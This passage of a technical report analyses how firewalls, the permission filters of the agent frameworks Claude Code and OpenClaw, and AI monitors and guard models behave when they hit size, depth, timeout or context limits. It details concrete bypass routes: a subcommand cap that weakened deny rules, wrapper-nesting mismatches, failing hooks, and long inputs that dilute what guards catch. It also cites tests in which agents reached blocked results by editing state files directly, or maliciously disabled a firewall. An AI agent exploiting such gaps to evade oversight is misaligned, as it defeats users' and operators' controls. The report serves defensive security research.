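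Customers can also switch off enforcement while inspection continues. The firewall then accepts requests of up to 4 GB, the surrounding service's maximum, but still reads only as far as the inspection limit. In Microsoft's demonstration, the firewall blocks an attack near the end of a 99.82 KB body. The inspection limit was 100 KB, so the firewall read the entire body. The test shows that inspection works without enforcement, but it doesn't cover a body longer than the inspection limit.

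ModSecurity rejects oversize requests by default. ModSecurity's *Have you ever wondered what exactly the request body limits mean* (2026) gives the standard limits as 12.5 MB for a whole body and 128 KB for everything in it except uploaded files. An administrator can instead choose partial processing, which checks the body up to the limit and ignores the rest. The project demonstrated this with three small files, a 400-byte limit and a rule against a certain word. The rule caught the word when the file containing it came first, but not when that file came last.

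Partial processing exists mainly for detection-only mode, in which administrators watch what the firewall would block before letting it block anything. Rejecting large requests would disrupt the site during this trial. The recommended configuration starts in detection-only mode, which turns on partial processing automatically. The behavior is currently inconsistent, because ModSecurity still rejects requests over the 128 KB limit in this mode. After a long discussion among developers stalled, the project asked its users in February 2026 how the limits should work.

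The same configuration file rejects oversize requests, but for a web page that the site sends back, it checks only the first 512 KB and lets the rest through. ModSecurity describes this as "somewhat less secure" but says it doesn't break legitimate pages. The choice is easier to defend for responses because an attacker usually controls only the request, although private data could leak out through the response.

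ModSecurity limits the complexity of requests as well as their size. Its recommended settings cap the depth of nested JSON at 512 levels, the number of arguments at 1,000 and the work spent matching a regular expression. When a match exceeds its cap, the engine only records an internal error. A separate rule in the configuration file looks for the error and denies the request. Failing closed therefore depends on a rule that an administrator could remove.

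Liferay, a company that makes website software, documents a case in which a user couldn't log in after the ModSecurity firewall was introduced. The firewall had denied the login because a regular expression in one of its rules exceeded the cap. Raising the cap or rewriting the expression would be safer than removing the rule, but removing it is quicker.

### The Cloudflare outage of July 2019

Checking can also use too much computing power when the filter has no effective limit. On 2 July 2019, an engineer at Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects other companies' websites, released a new firewall rule containing a regular expression that backtracked heavily. Within minutes, the rule had used up the processing capacity for web traffic on Cloudflare's servers worldwide. Visitors to its customers' sites got error pages, and at one point traffic was down by 80%.

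Cloudflare had released the rule in a trial mode that only records what a rule would have done, as ModSecurity's detection-only mode does. The firewall still had to run the regular expression to get that result. A trial mode therefore prevents a wrong decision from affecting traffic, but it doesn't avoid the computation needed to reach that decision.

Graham-Cumming, who wrote Cloudflare's account of the outage, lists eleven contributing causes. A few weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed the firewall's protection against excessive processor use, during work partly meant to reduce that use. The tests checked whether rules blocked the right requests, but not how long the rules took to run. Cloudflare released most software in stages, starting with its own employees, but it sent firewall rules everywhere within seconds to respond quickly to new attacks.

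For people trying to reach these sites, the firewall had in effect failed closed on almost every request. Failing closed on one difficult request inconveniences one person, but here all requests shared the same processors, so a single rule that used too much processor time also stopped requests that were easy to check. Limiting the time the firewall spent on each request would have contained the damage, whether it then allowed or blocked requests that reached the limit.

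Blocking traffic had become so harmful that Cloudflare's engineers ended the outage by switching off the firewall worldwide at 14:07, letting traffic through without its checks. Traffic was back to normal by 14:09, 27 minutes after the rule's release. The engineers turned the firewall back on 45 minutes after the shutdown, at 14:52, once they had confirmed the cause. Cloudflare's other protections stayed on throughout.

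Cloudflare restored the missing protection, a resource limit, and inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules for similar expressions. It also planned to measure the speed of every rule before release, introduce non-emergency rules in stages, and move to a matching engine with guaranteed running times. The new engine would remove the cause of this outage, but Cloudflare also needs to decide what happens to a request when the resource limit stops its check early.

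## How do agent frameworks behave at their own limits?

Agent developers must decide what happens to a tool call that is too large to check, as firewall developers must for requests. In 2026, the developers of Claude Code and OpenClaw fixed several defaults that had let calls through, or made them easier to approve, when a check reached its limit. The limits concerned the number of commands in one line, the depth of nested wrappers, and the time or reliability of custom checks.

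### More than 50 parts

In early 2026, Claude Code checked each part of a joined command separately only if the command had 50 parts or fewer. The security company Adversa AI found this limit in Claude Code's leaked source code, according to SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*. For commands with more parts, Claude Code asked the user for permission, even when a deny rule covered one of the parts.

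The cap was meant to stop long lines of commands from freezing the interface. Cyber Security News reports that the freezes happened because Claude Code analysed every part of a line separately, and that its engineers reasoned people rarely join so many commands by hand. That is probably true, but in an agent the model writes the commands, and an injected instruction can influence how many it joins.

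Let x be a line with parts x₁ to xₙ, and let R be the decision that the rules give for one part. With the cap, the filter's decision was

F(x) = min(R(x₁), …, R(xₙ)) if n ≤ 50, and ask if n > 50.

If the rules allowed every part, exceeding the cap changed the answer from allow to ask, so the user got an unnecessary prompt. If the rules denied one part, exceeding the cap changed the answer from deny to ask. The fallback therefore failed closed for allow rules and partly open for deny rules.

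Without a cap, adding a part to a line can never make the decision more permissive, because adding an item to a list can't raise its minimum. The cap broke that property. Even without knowing of any attack, developers can test for it by lengthening commands that the rules deny and checking that they are still denied.

The effect of the change from deny to ask depended on who or what answered the prompt. Salmon (2026), in *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows*, reports that security specialists were most worried about the automated systems that build and test software. Many of these run unattended and approve prompts automatically. Deny rules normally hold even there, but once a denial became a prompt, a session that approved every prompt would have allowed the denied action.

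The cap is dangerous when combined with automatic approval. Running unattended isn't enough by itself, because at Claude Code's current defaults a non-interactive run refuses any call that needs approval.

VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that Anthropic has shipped a fix and that the flaw affected older versions. Which version fixed it is less clear. The entries for late March to mid-April 2026 in Anthropic's *Changelog* don't mention a limit of 50. The closest entry, for version 2.1.90 on 1 April, fixes deny rules that weakened when Claude Code failed to parse a command, but it concerns the PowerShell tool, not the Bash tool. Anthropic now documents that a deny rule applies to every part of a line.

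### Other routes from deny to ask

The 50-part cap was one of several ways a denial could become a prompt. Anthropic fixed two others in consecutive releases. Until version 2.1.98, on 9 April, Claude Code could turn a shell denial into a prompt when a line both changed folder and piped output between commands. Until version 2.1.101, a day later, a hook that answered "ask" could override a deny rule. On 6 November, Anthropic changed a third case, in which an ask rule for one exact command led to a prompt even though a broader deny rule covered it.

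None of the three results should occur under the documented order, which is deny, then ask, then allow. Each involved a different part of the program, which suggests it is hard to make every route through a permission filter follow that order.

In the same November release, Anthropic added a setting that makes such errors less serious in unattended sessions. With it on, Claude Code denies any call that would otherwise wait for a person, and the agent continues its turn. A call that should have been denied, but wrongly led to a question instead, is therefore still refused. However, Claude Code also refuses harmless calls that no rule covers.

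Anthropic made a narrower change of this kind in October. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code prompted the user before certain dangerous deletions. In the desktop app and the VS Code editor, it now refuses them and tells the model to rewrite the command, so an unattended session doesn't stall.

### A limit measured in characters

Anthropic now documents a 10,000-character limit for shell commands. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user to approve any command that is longer or that it can't parse.

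A character limit is easier to enforce than a limit on parts, because a program can measure a command's length before parsing it. A count of parts is correct only if the parser has split the line correctly. A character limit also restricts the number of parts and the depth of nesting, since every part and every level takes at least one character. But it is much looser than the old cap. If each part and its joining operator take 10 characters on average, a 10,000-character line has 1,000 parts, 20 times the old cap.

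When a filter can't parse a command, asking the user is more cautious than running the command without a prompt. But asking is less cautious than denying, which matters if the command contains something a deny rule forbids. Unless the filter can still find the forbidden part, it will ask the user about a command it should have denied.

A person asked to approve a 10,000-character command has 125 lines to read on a terminal 80 characters wide. Anthropic has begun to account for this in Claude Code. Since 30 October, users can no longer approve a call from the list of recently blocked calls if they can't read it in full, for example because the terminal window is too short. Claude Code also offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would cover. For a joined command, it saves up to five separate rules, one for each part that needs approval, instead of one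 rule for the whole line.

### Two depth limits in OpenClaw

A wrapper can run another wrapper, and so on until the last one runs the actual command. OpenClaw removes these layers to check whether the command inside starts a shell, because a user can require approval for that. Both the approval check, which determines whether to ask the user, and the execution planner, which determines what to run, stop removing layers after a certain number.

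GitLab's *GHSA-ccg8-46r6-9qgj* (2026), an advisory dated 3 March, describes a mismatch between the parts of OpenClaw that interpret wrappers. When a command had enough layers of wrappers, OpenClaw no longer detected that it started a shell but still matched it to the allowlist, so the command could run without the expected prompt. This affected users who had set OpenClaw to run allowlisted commands and ask about all others. Version 2026.2.24 fixed the problem.

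Six days later, GitLab's *GHSA-r6qf-8968-wj9q* (2026) described a similar mismatch between an approval check and a planner. In simplified form, if the limit is d, the approval check recognised a shell inside fewer than d wrappers, while the planner found one inside up to d. With exactly d wrappers, the planner prepared to run a shell that the approval check had missed.

Programmers call this an off-by-one error. Ordinary use is unlikely to reveal it because people rarely need to nest wrappers so deeply, and tests of typical commands won't reveal it either. Developers need to test depths just below, at and just above the limit, and compare the two components' results at each depth.

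The error can span more than one level. If the approval check stops after *a* layers and the planner stops after a larger number, *b*, they disagree at every depth from *a* + 1 to *b*. This is a parser differential like those between firewalls and web frameworks, although here one project wrote both components. GitLab classifies the second flaw as both an interpretation conflict and an authorisation error. It rates both flaws medium severity, but the second as harder to exploit.

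OpenClaw's fix in version 2026.3.7 keeps the approval check working at the limit and refuses anything deeper. According to GitLab, the check now matches the execution plan, and legitimate commands with only a few wrappers still work.

Aligning the limits removes the disagreement at depths that both components can analyse. It doesn't help with deeper commands, because neither component reaches the command inside the wrappers. The operating system will still run the wrappers one after another, however many there are, so OpenClaw has to refuse these commands to stay safe. Refusal also makes a future mismatch less dangerous. If the approval check refuses every command that exceeds its limit, a planner with a higher limit never receives those commands, and the mismatch only causes some needless refusals.

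### When a custom check crashes or stalls

An organisation might use a hook, a custom check in Claude Code, to enforce a policy that is too complicated for a permission rule. By default, a hook that crashes, is missing or times out doesn't block the call, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. The call goes on to the remaining checks as if the hook had returned no decision. Deny rules still apply, but a policy that exists only in the hook isn't enforced. Anthropic warns that a policy hook with a wrong path or a crashing script "lets everything through".

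Hooks that run a command, contact a web server or call an external tool have 600 seconds to finish by default. When the time runs out, Claude Code cancels the hook and discards its output. A stalled check can therefore delay a tool call for ten minutes without blocking it. At the matching speed assumed in the previous section, a badly written regular expression could take more than ten minutes to check a text of only 36 characters.

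Letting calls continue when a hook fails makes more sense for hooks in general than for security checks. People also use hooks to format code, keep logs and send notifications, and few would want a broken notification script to stop all work. MITRE describes this as the wish to "fail functional". But the same default also applied to a hook that existed only to prevent something.

### The exit code that doesn't block

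When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code. On Unix-like systems, 0 means success and any other number, most commonly 1, means failure. People who write policy scripts therefore tend to return 1 to reject a call, but in Claude Code an exit code of 1 doesn't block the call.

| Exit code | Typical cause | What happens to the tool call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The script finished normally | It continues, unless the script printed a decision to block it |
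| 1 | The script crashed, or its author meant to reject the call | It continues, and the user sees an error notice |
| 2 | The author followed Claude Code's convention for blocking | Claude Code blocks it |
| 127 | The shell couldn't find the script | It continues, and the user sees an error notice |

The table applies only to failing scripts that print nothing or plain text. If a script prints a valid JSON decision and then exits with code 1, Claude Code follows the decision and ignores the exit code. An author who tests only scripts of this kind might not discover that exit code 1 has no effect by itself.

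A person may spot the problem from the error notice, and Anthropic advises authors to watch for it the first time a policy hook runs. In an unattended session, the notice may go unseen.

Exit code 2 doesn't work in every hook either. Claude Code has some hooks that run before every call and others that run only when a call needs a permission decision. It ignores code 2 from the second kind, so the hook's author has to return a denial in JSON instead. Moving a working script from the first kind of hook to the second could therefore stop it from blocking calls, even though its code hasn't changed. According to the changelog, before version 2.1.90 code 2 could also fail in hooks where it normally works, because a hook that printed JSON and exited with code 2 didn't correctly block the call.

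If a script hands its decision to a background process and exits, Claude Code stops reading the output shortly afterwards, so a denial that arrives later has no effect. But if a script prints an approval and leaves a background process attached to the same output, Claude Code treats the output as suspect and blocks the call.

### Making failure block the call

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes a failed hook block the action. It is available for hooks that run a command or contact a web server. With the setting on, Claude Code counts each of these as a failure:

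- The hook can't start, for example because the script is missing.
- The script exits with a code other than 0 or 2, even if it printed an approval.
- A web hook can't connect, or its server returns an error.
- The hook runs out of time.
- The hook prints a decision that Claude Code can't parse or that has the wrong structure.

Code 1 blocks a call once the setting is on, as many authors expected all along. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by turning it on with the script missing and asking Claude to run a harmless command. Claude Code should refuse it.

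The setting is off by default, so policy hooks written before October keep the old behaviour until someone edits them. It has no effect on hooks that run in the background, because the action doesn't wait for them. It also doesn't affect hooks that run when the agent is about to stop, because blocking at that point sends the agent back to work, and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run.

On Windows, whether a failed hook blocks a call by default can depend on which other software is installed. Claude Code normally runs hook scripts in Git Bash, a version of the Bash shell for Windows, and uses PowerShell if it can't find Git Bash. Under PowerShell, a failed hook can block the call even when the author hasn't chosen a setting. If someone later installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, the same hook stops blocking when it fails. Anthropic advises authors to set the behaviour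 explicitly, which prevents an unrelated installation from changing it.

Anthropic added two other optional controls in the spring. One, from 25 March, makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox is switched on but can't start, instead of running commands without it. The other, from 4 April, stops Claude Code from starting until it has fetched the organisation's current settings. An administrator has to know about each control and turn it on.

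### Different defaults for similar checks

Developers who build their own agents on Claude Code can write a hook as a function inside their application, which Anthropic calls a callback. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* explains that a callback can let the agent continue without waiting, but the callback then can't block the call, so this option suits logging and is useless for a security check.

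Callbacks and ordinary hooks can make the same decision from the same information, but they default to different behavior when they fail. Plugins (installable extensions) can add another kind of hook that runs as a function inside Claude Code.

| Kind of check | If it runs out of time | Other failures | What Anthropic added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command or web hook | The call continues | The call continues | A setting that makes failure block the call (October) |
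| Hook that calls an external tool | The call continues | The call continues | No equivalent setting |
| Callback in a developer's application | Claude Code blocks the call | The call continues | A setting that makes failure block the call (November) |
| Function in a plugin | Depends on how the author handles errors | Claude Code refuses the call if it can't pass it to the function or get the answer back | The refusal became the default (October) |

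A callback that times out fails closed, so a developer who tests only with a slow callback could wrongly conclude that a crash does too. Converting the callback to a command hook removes the protection against timeouts unless the developer also turns on the new setting.

The plugin change is the only one in the table that made failing closed the default. Before 14 October, an action could go ahead if Claude Code couldn't pass it to the plugin's function or receive the answer. The same release limited the values these functions return to a depth of 28,000 levels. Claude Code rejects deeper values with an error that names the limit. Because it now refuses an action when it can't get an answer, a decision that exceeds the limit should lead to a refusal instead of an unchecked call.

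### Limits on the checks themselves

Some limits determine whether a check runs at all. A hook in Claude Code can have a condition, such as running only for commands of a certain program, which avoids starting a script for every call. Anthropic introduced these conditions on 26 March 2026. Until a fix on 1 April, they didn't match joined commands or commands that began by setting an environment variable, so Claude Code could skip the hook for these more complicated commands.

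Claude Code now runs a hook regardless of its condition when it can't determine which commands a line contains. This way of failing closed has an unusually small downside, since it only adds a run of a script that can still approve a harmless command. Anthropic still describes the conditions as best-effort and recommends permission rules for anything that Claude Code must always allow or deny.

Claude Code also limits how many hooks it will register. A skill, which is a packaged set of instructions for the agent, can include its own hooks. Since October, the skills from one source, such as a project or a plugin, can together register at most 1,024 hooks in a session. A skill that would push the total past that limit still runs, but without any of its hooks. The skill's name appears in the debugging log, but only if the user has turned on debugging.

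Few people will ever have 1,024 hooks, and the 50-part cap rests on a similar assumption. Hooks add up over a session, so a skill whose hooks work in one session could run without them in another if the agent uses it later. Refusing to run the skill would be safer. Anthropic did something closer to that for organisations that accept hooks only from plugins and centrally managed settings. When such a policy excludes a skill's hooks, the skill also loses the tool permissions it would otherwise have brought.

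When an agent framework reaches a limit, it can queue the remaining checks instead of letting the call through unchecked or refusing it. Claude Code runs at most 12 model-based hooks at once for a single event and queues the rest. Each hook's timeout starts when the hook does, so time in the queue doesn't count against it. The user waits longer, but every hook still runs.

### Old and new behaviour

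| Limit or failure | Old behaviour | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude Code command with more than 50 parts | Claude Code asked, even if a rule denied one part | A deny rule applies if any part matches; commands over 10,000 characters prompt in Manual mode |
| A Claude Code prompt that nobody is there to answer | The result depended on the session's mode | The user can choose to have Claude Code deny every such call |
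| An OpenClaw command with wrappers nested exactly to the limit | The approval check could miss a shell that the planner would run | Both follow the same rule, and OpenClaw refuses deeper nesting |
| A command or web hook that crashes, is missing or times out | The call continued to the remaining checks | The same by default; the author can choose to block the call |
| A callback that crashes | The call continued | The same by default; the developer can choose to block the call |
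| A plugin function that can't receive a call or return its answer | The call could go ahead | Claude Code refuses the call |
| A hook condition applied to a joined command | Claude Code could skip the hook | Claude Code checks every part, and runs the hook if it can't identify the commands |
| A skill that takes its source past 1,024 hooks | No such limit | The skill runs without its hooks |

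## Do model-based reviewers cope better with long inputs?

A model-based reviewer reads a call together with part of the conversation and estimates what the call would do and whether the user asked for it, whereas a permission rule only matches the call's text. The reviewer needs no fixed cap on joined commands or layers of wrappers. But it can read only as much text as fits in its context window, and its accuracy can fall well before the window is full.

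An agent can write a script to a file and run it a few calls later with a command that may match a harmless pattern. Anthropic instructs the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode to judge the script's contents instead of the command that runs it. If a script assembles a shell command from pieces, the reviewer should work out the finished command from the conversation before it lets the script run.

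The reviewer's policy is written in ordinary sentences instead of patterns. According to Anthropic, hard denials always apply, and the built-in one covers data theft. Soft denials cover destructive actions, but a listed exception or a specific request from the user can override them. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a forced push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, but a request to force-push that branch does. No text pattern could make this distinction, because the command is the same in both cases.

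### What reaches the reviewer

Permission rules still come first in auto mode, so the reviewer doesn't receive every call. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to let any code run, but narrow ones can still approve a call. Read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder also skip the reviewer. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests. If it blocks a call, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user.

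A narrow allow rule can still let through a harmful argument that its author didn't anticipate. Anthropic therefore offers a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands in auto mode, which adds a short delay to each command the rules would have approved.

The reviewer normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, whichever model the agent uses. It receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except read-only ones such as searches. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

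Both omissions are meant to keep the reviewer from being persuaded to make a bad decision. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it, and a web page might contain injected instructions. Anthropic argues that the reviewer rarely needs to see the tool results. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to an outside address, sending them conflicts with the user's request whether or not the reviewer has seen the file.

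The drawback is that the reviewer often can't determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the agent may have looked up the number or made it up. Claude Code now gives the reviewer some of the missing facts. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it checks whether any such work exists and passes the result to the reviewer.

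When Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs, adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages led to the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A separate probe scans tool results for injected instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any. To succeed, an injection has to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and produce a call that the reviewer accepts.

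Independent evidence supports judging an agent's actions rather than the content of the conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts. It measured how often a monitor scored a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. On prompt injection, monitors that judged actions reached 0.99, while those that judged content reached 0.52.

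The action monitors also scored 0.95 on transcripts in which a user split a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. But every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm at the right time, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. Timing matters even more for a permission filter, because an alarm raised after the call has run can't undo it.

### Two stages and their errors

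The reviewer works in two stages. A fast stage, instructed to err towards blocking, answers yes or no without written reasoning. If it allows the call, the call runs; otherwise, a second stage rereads the same material, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision. Most calls pass the fast stage, so few need the slower, more expensive reasoning.

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast stage alone and for both stages together.

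| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduces interruptions but increases misses, because all it can do is withdraw objections. With joined commands, a filter returns the strictest of several decisions. Here it returns the more permissive of two:

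F(x) = max(F_fast(x), F_reasoning(x)), where deny < allow.

If the fast stage misses a share m₁ of dangerous calls, and the reasoning stage wrongly clears a share m₂ of those the fast stage catches, the total miss rate is m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂. Anthropic's figures imply that the reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data-theft attempts that the fast stage had caught.

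The fast stage alone would be hard to use because it would block too many harmless calls. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session of harmless work would reach the 20-block limit after about 235 reviewed calls, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%.

The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample is small because Anthropic needed real sessions in which an agent had attempted something dangerous. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, so most of these misses did not come from text that was too complicated to follow. For example, the reviewer treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as approval for a forced push.

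### Outside tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or acceptable risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits inside the project, which skip the reviewer. The reviewer judged the other 160. It missed 70.3% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to their much harder workload.

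A better reviewer wouldn't solve the problem of unreviewed edits. When the usual command for a cleanup task was unavailable, agents tended to edit the underlying state files directly, which had an equivalent effect. On these tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions it should have blocked. This is a failure of complete mediation, since the agent could reach the same result by a route the filter didn't check.

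Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

Apollo repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the withheld attacks is better evidence of general improvement, because Anthropic could have tuned the reviewer to the shared ones. Neither rate is directly comparable with the 17% or the 81%, because each test used different kinds of actions.

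Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the reviewer had very little to catch.

### When the reviewer gives no verdict

A long session can outgrow the reviewer's context window, and the reviewer can also be overloaded or unreachable. Claude Code first tries to compact an overlong conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. If that fails, or the reviewer returns no verdict for another reason, the outcome depends on the case, according to Anthropic.

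| Problem | What happens to the call |
|---|---|
| The conversation is too long for a review that Claude Code requests itself, and a user is present | Claude Code asks the user |
| The same, in an unattended run with no approval function | The call doesn't run, but the session continues |
| The conversation is too long for a review built into Anthropic's servers | Claude Code denies the call |
| The reviewer is overloaded, times out or can't be reached | The call doesn't run, and the agent usually tries again |
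| A separate safety check refuses the request to the reviewer | Claude Code denies the call and tells the agent that this is not a judgement about the action |
| A hook changes the call after a server has reviewed it | Claude Code denies the call, and the agent can submit it again for review |

In all these cases, the call doesn't run unless a person approves it or a later review allows it. The behavior in the last row prevents a time-of-check-to-time-of-use error. When Anthropic's servers review the calls, auto mode also stops the agent's turn after ten consecutive responses without a verdict.

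Compaction can cause a failure that produces no error. If a user tells the agent not to push any code, the reviewer treats that as a reason to block pushes. But it looks for the instruction in the conversation each time, so if compaction has removed the message, the reviewer returns a normal verdict based on an incomplete record. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold, because rules don't depend on the conversation.

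### Guard models with short windows

Many applications screen text with guard models, which are usually much smaller than the models they protect. The guard model Llama Prompt Guard 2 reads only 512 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one). *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with GPT-5.1, which can read 400,000 tokens. When an input is too long, a guard model either truncates it or splits it into pieces and scores each one separately. The program around the guard model often takes the highest score for the whole input.

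Truncating the input has the same weakness as a firewall that inspects only the beginning of a request. The first 512 tokens of a 400,000-token input are about 0.13% of it. Splitting the input into 512-token pieces covers everything but requires 782 checks. If each harmless piece has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, about 54% of harmless inputs of that length would cause at least one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

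Splitting can also separate passages that make sense only together. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) raises this objection to checking long texts one sentence at a time, and also notes that doing so is expensive. Zhou and colleagues found that several widely used guard models reliably caught malicious prompts in short inputs but could miss them in overlong ones.

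A longer context window alone doesn't solve the problem. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations on inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the share of harmful inputs that the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%.

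As inputs grew, the guards' accuracy on harmless inputs fell by only 1.3 points on average. Most of their new errors were allowing harmful text, so they weren't simply becoming more erratic.

Chen and colleagues also filled long inputs with copies of the harmful passage to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5% with these copies and from 76.0% to 25.1% with harmless filler, so dilution accounted for most of the decline. Splitting inputs into pieces, which makes a harmful passage a larger share of the piece that contains it, improved the average performance of six guards by 22% across five benchmarks.

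Some guards also gave answers that didn't follow the required format. At the longest length, this happened in up to 39.7% of one model's outputs. A program that treats an unreadable answer as "safe" would fail open on those inputs. Some developers now test their guards on long text. *AprielGuard* (2025), for example, describes a guard model and includes tests on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

### Larger models and longer transcripts

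The most capable general-purpose models can read far longer texts, but they also miss more as transcripts grow. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors of coding agents, adjusting the instructions so that each monitor raised false alarms on fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. In one test, the agent maliciously disabled a firewall. The monitors missed this 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity were added before the original transcript.

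Detection was worst when the dangerous action was in the middle. With 500,000 harmless tokens before it and 100,000 after it, a monitor that didn't reason before answering caught 5% of cases. A permission filter avoids part of this problem because it checks each call while it is still the latest event. *Classifier Context Rot* found that checking more often during a session helped for the same reason. But in the 800,000-token test, nothing came after the dangerous transcript, so checking the latest call doesn't remove the problem entirely.

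Other remedies had mixed results:

- More reasoning usually improved detection. This is a possible concern for auto mode, because its fast stage doesn't reason, and a dangerous call that passes it never reaches the reasoning stage.
- Reminders after every tool call helped the monitors catch obvious attacks but not subtle ones.
- Extra training of an older model, GPT-4.1, greatly improved its results on tests that closely resembled the training examples. It didn't produce a clear improvement on the firewall test.

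These monitors searched a whole transcript for any harmful action, while auto mode's reviewer judges one pending call. Auto mode also withholds tool results, which makes the transcript much shorter. The decline in auto mode could therefore be smaller, but the study doesn't measure it.

In Anthropic's own experiment, which also measured human reviewers, auto mode's block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. This result is encouraging for ordinary use, but the commands were clearly dangerous, and the longest sessions Anthropic describes had 50 or more earlier prompts. The experiment doesn't show how the reviewer would handle a subtle action after hundreds of thousands of tokens.

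Xu (2026) found in *The Oversight Gap* that the effect of length depends heavily on the model. Seven models compared two runs of the same request to detect whether the answer depended on another customer's private data. As the transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, two models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed flat or improved by up to 9. Average accuracy fell gradually, a pattern none of the individual models showed. Results on short transcripts didn't predict which models would fail, so developers need to test the model they use and test again when they replace it.

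A reviewer can be a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes text, instead of a separate language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such classifiers, called probes. They were difficult to train on long inputs, but a new design handled those inputs better than earlier designs did. The best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at a fraction of the cost.

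### Limits that better models don't remove

A more capable reviewer can't help if the text it receives would look the same whether or not the action was safe. Xu expresses this limit mathematically. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts from safe runs, and P₁ that of transcripts from unsafe runs. Their total variation distance, TV, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe runs, and it can't exceed

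½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

If TV is 0, no monitor can exceed 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. A permission filter can face this situation when a command uses indirection, such as deleting a folder named by a variable whose value appears nowhere in the conversation.

Models can also perform far below the limit. In one of Xu's tests, TV was 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. In a related comparison, telling the models exactly what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. When a designer can state a condition exactly, ordinary code may therefore check it more reliably than a model.

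Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit that applies even when the harmful instruction is in the text. They show that there are language models for which no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but can't be solved without a set amount of computation.
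- The filter runs significantly faster than the model it protects.
- The filter's designers can query the model, but the filter can't inspect the model's internal workings.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter must accept them with high probability.

Auto mode partly fits the second assumption, because its reviewer may run on a smaller model than the agent and its fast stage uses little computation. But the theorem is about the worst case. It shows that some model and some prompts would defeat every such filter, not that current models have this weakness or that filters often miss ordinary attacks. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real thefts.

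The theorem also concerns prompts, while auto mode's reviewer judges actions. Ball and colleagues prove a related result about a model's outputs, which holds even for filters that use more computing time than the model. That result matters only where harm is difficult to judge from the output, as with a business plan whose consequences are hard to foresee. Many dangerous tool calls, such as deleting a production database, are much easier to recognise.

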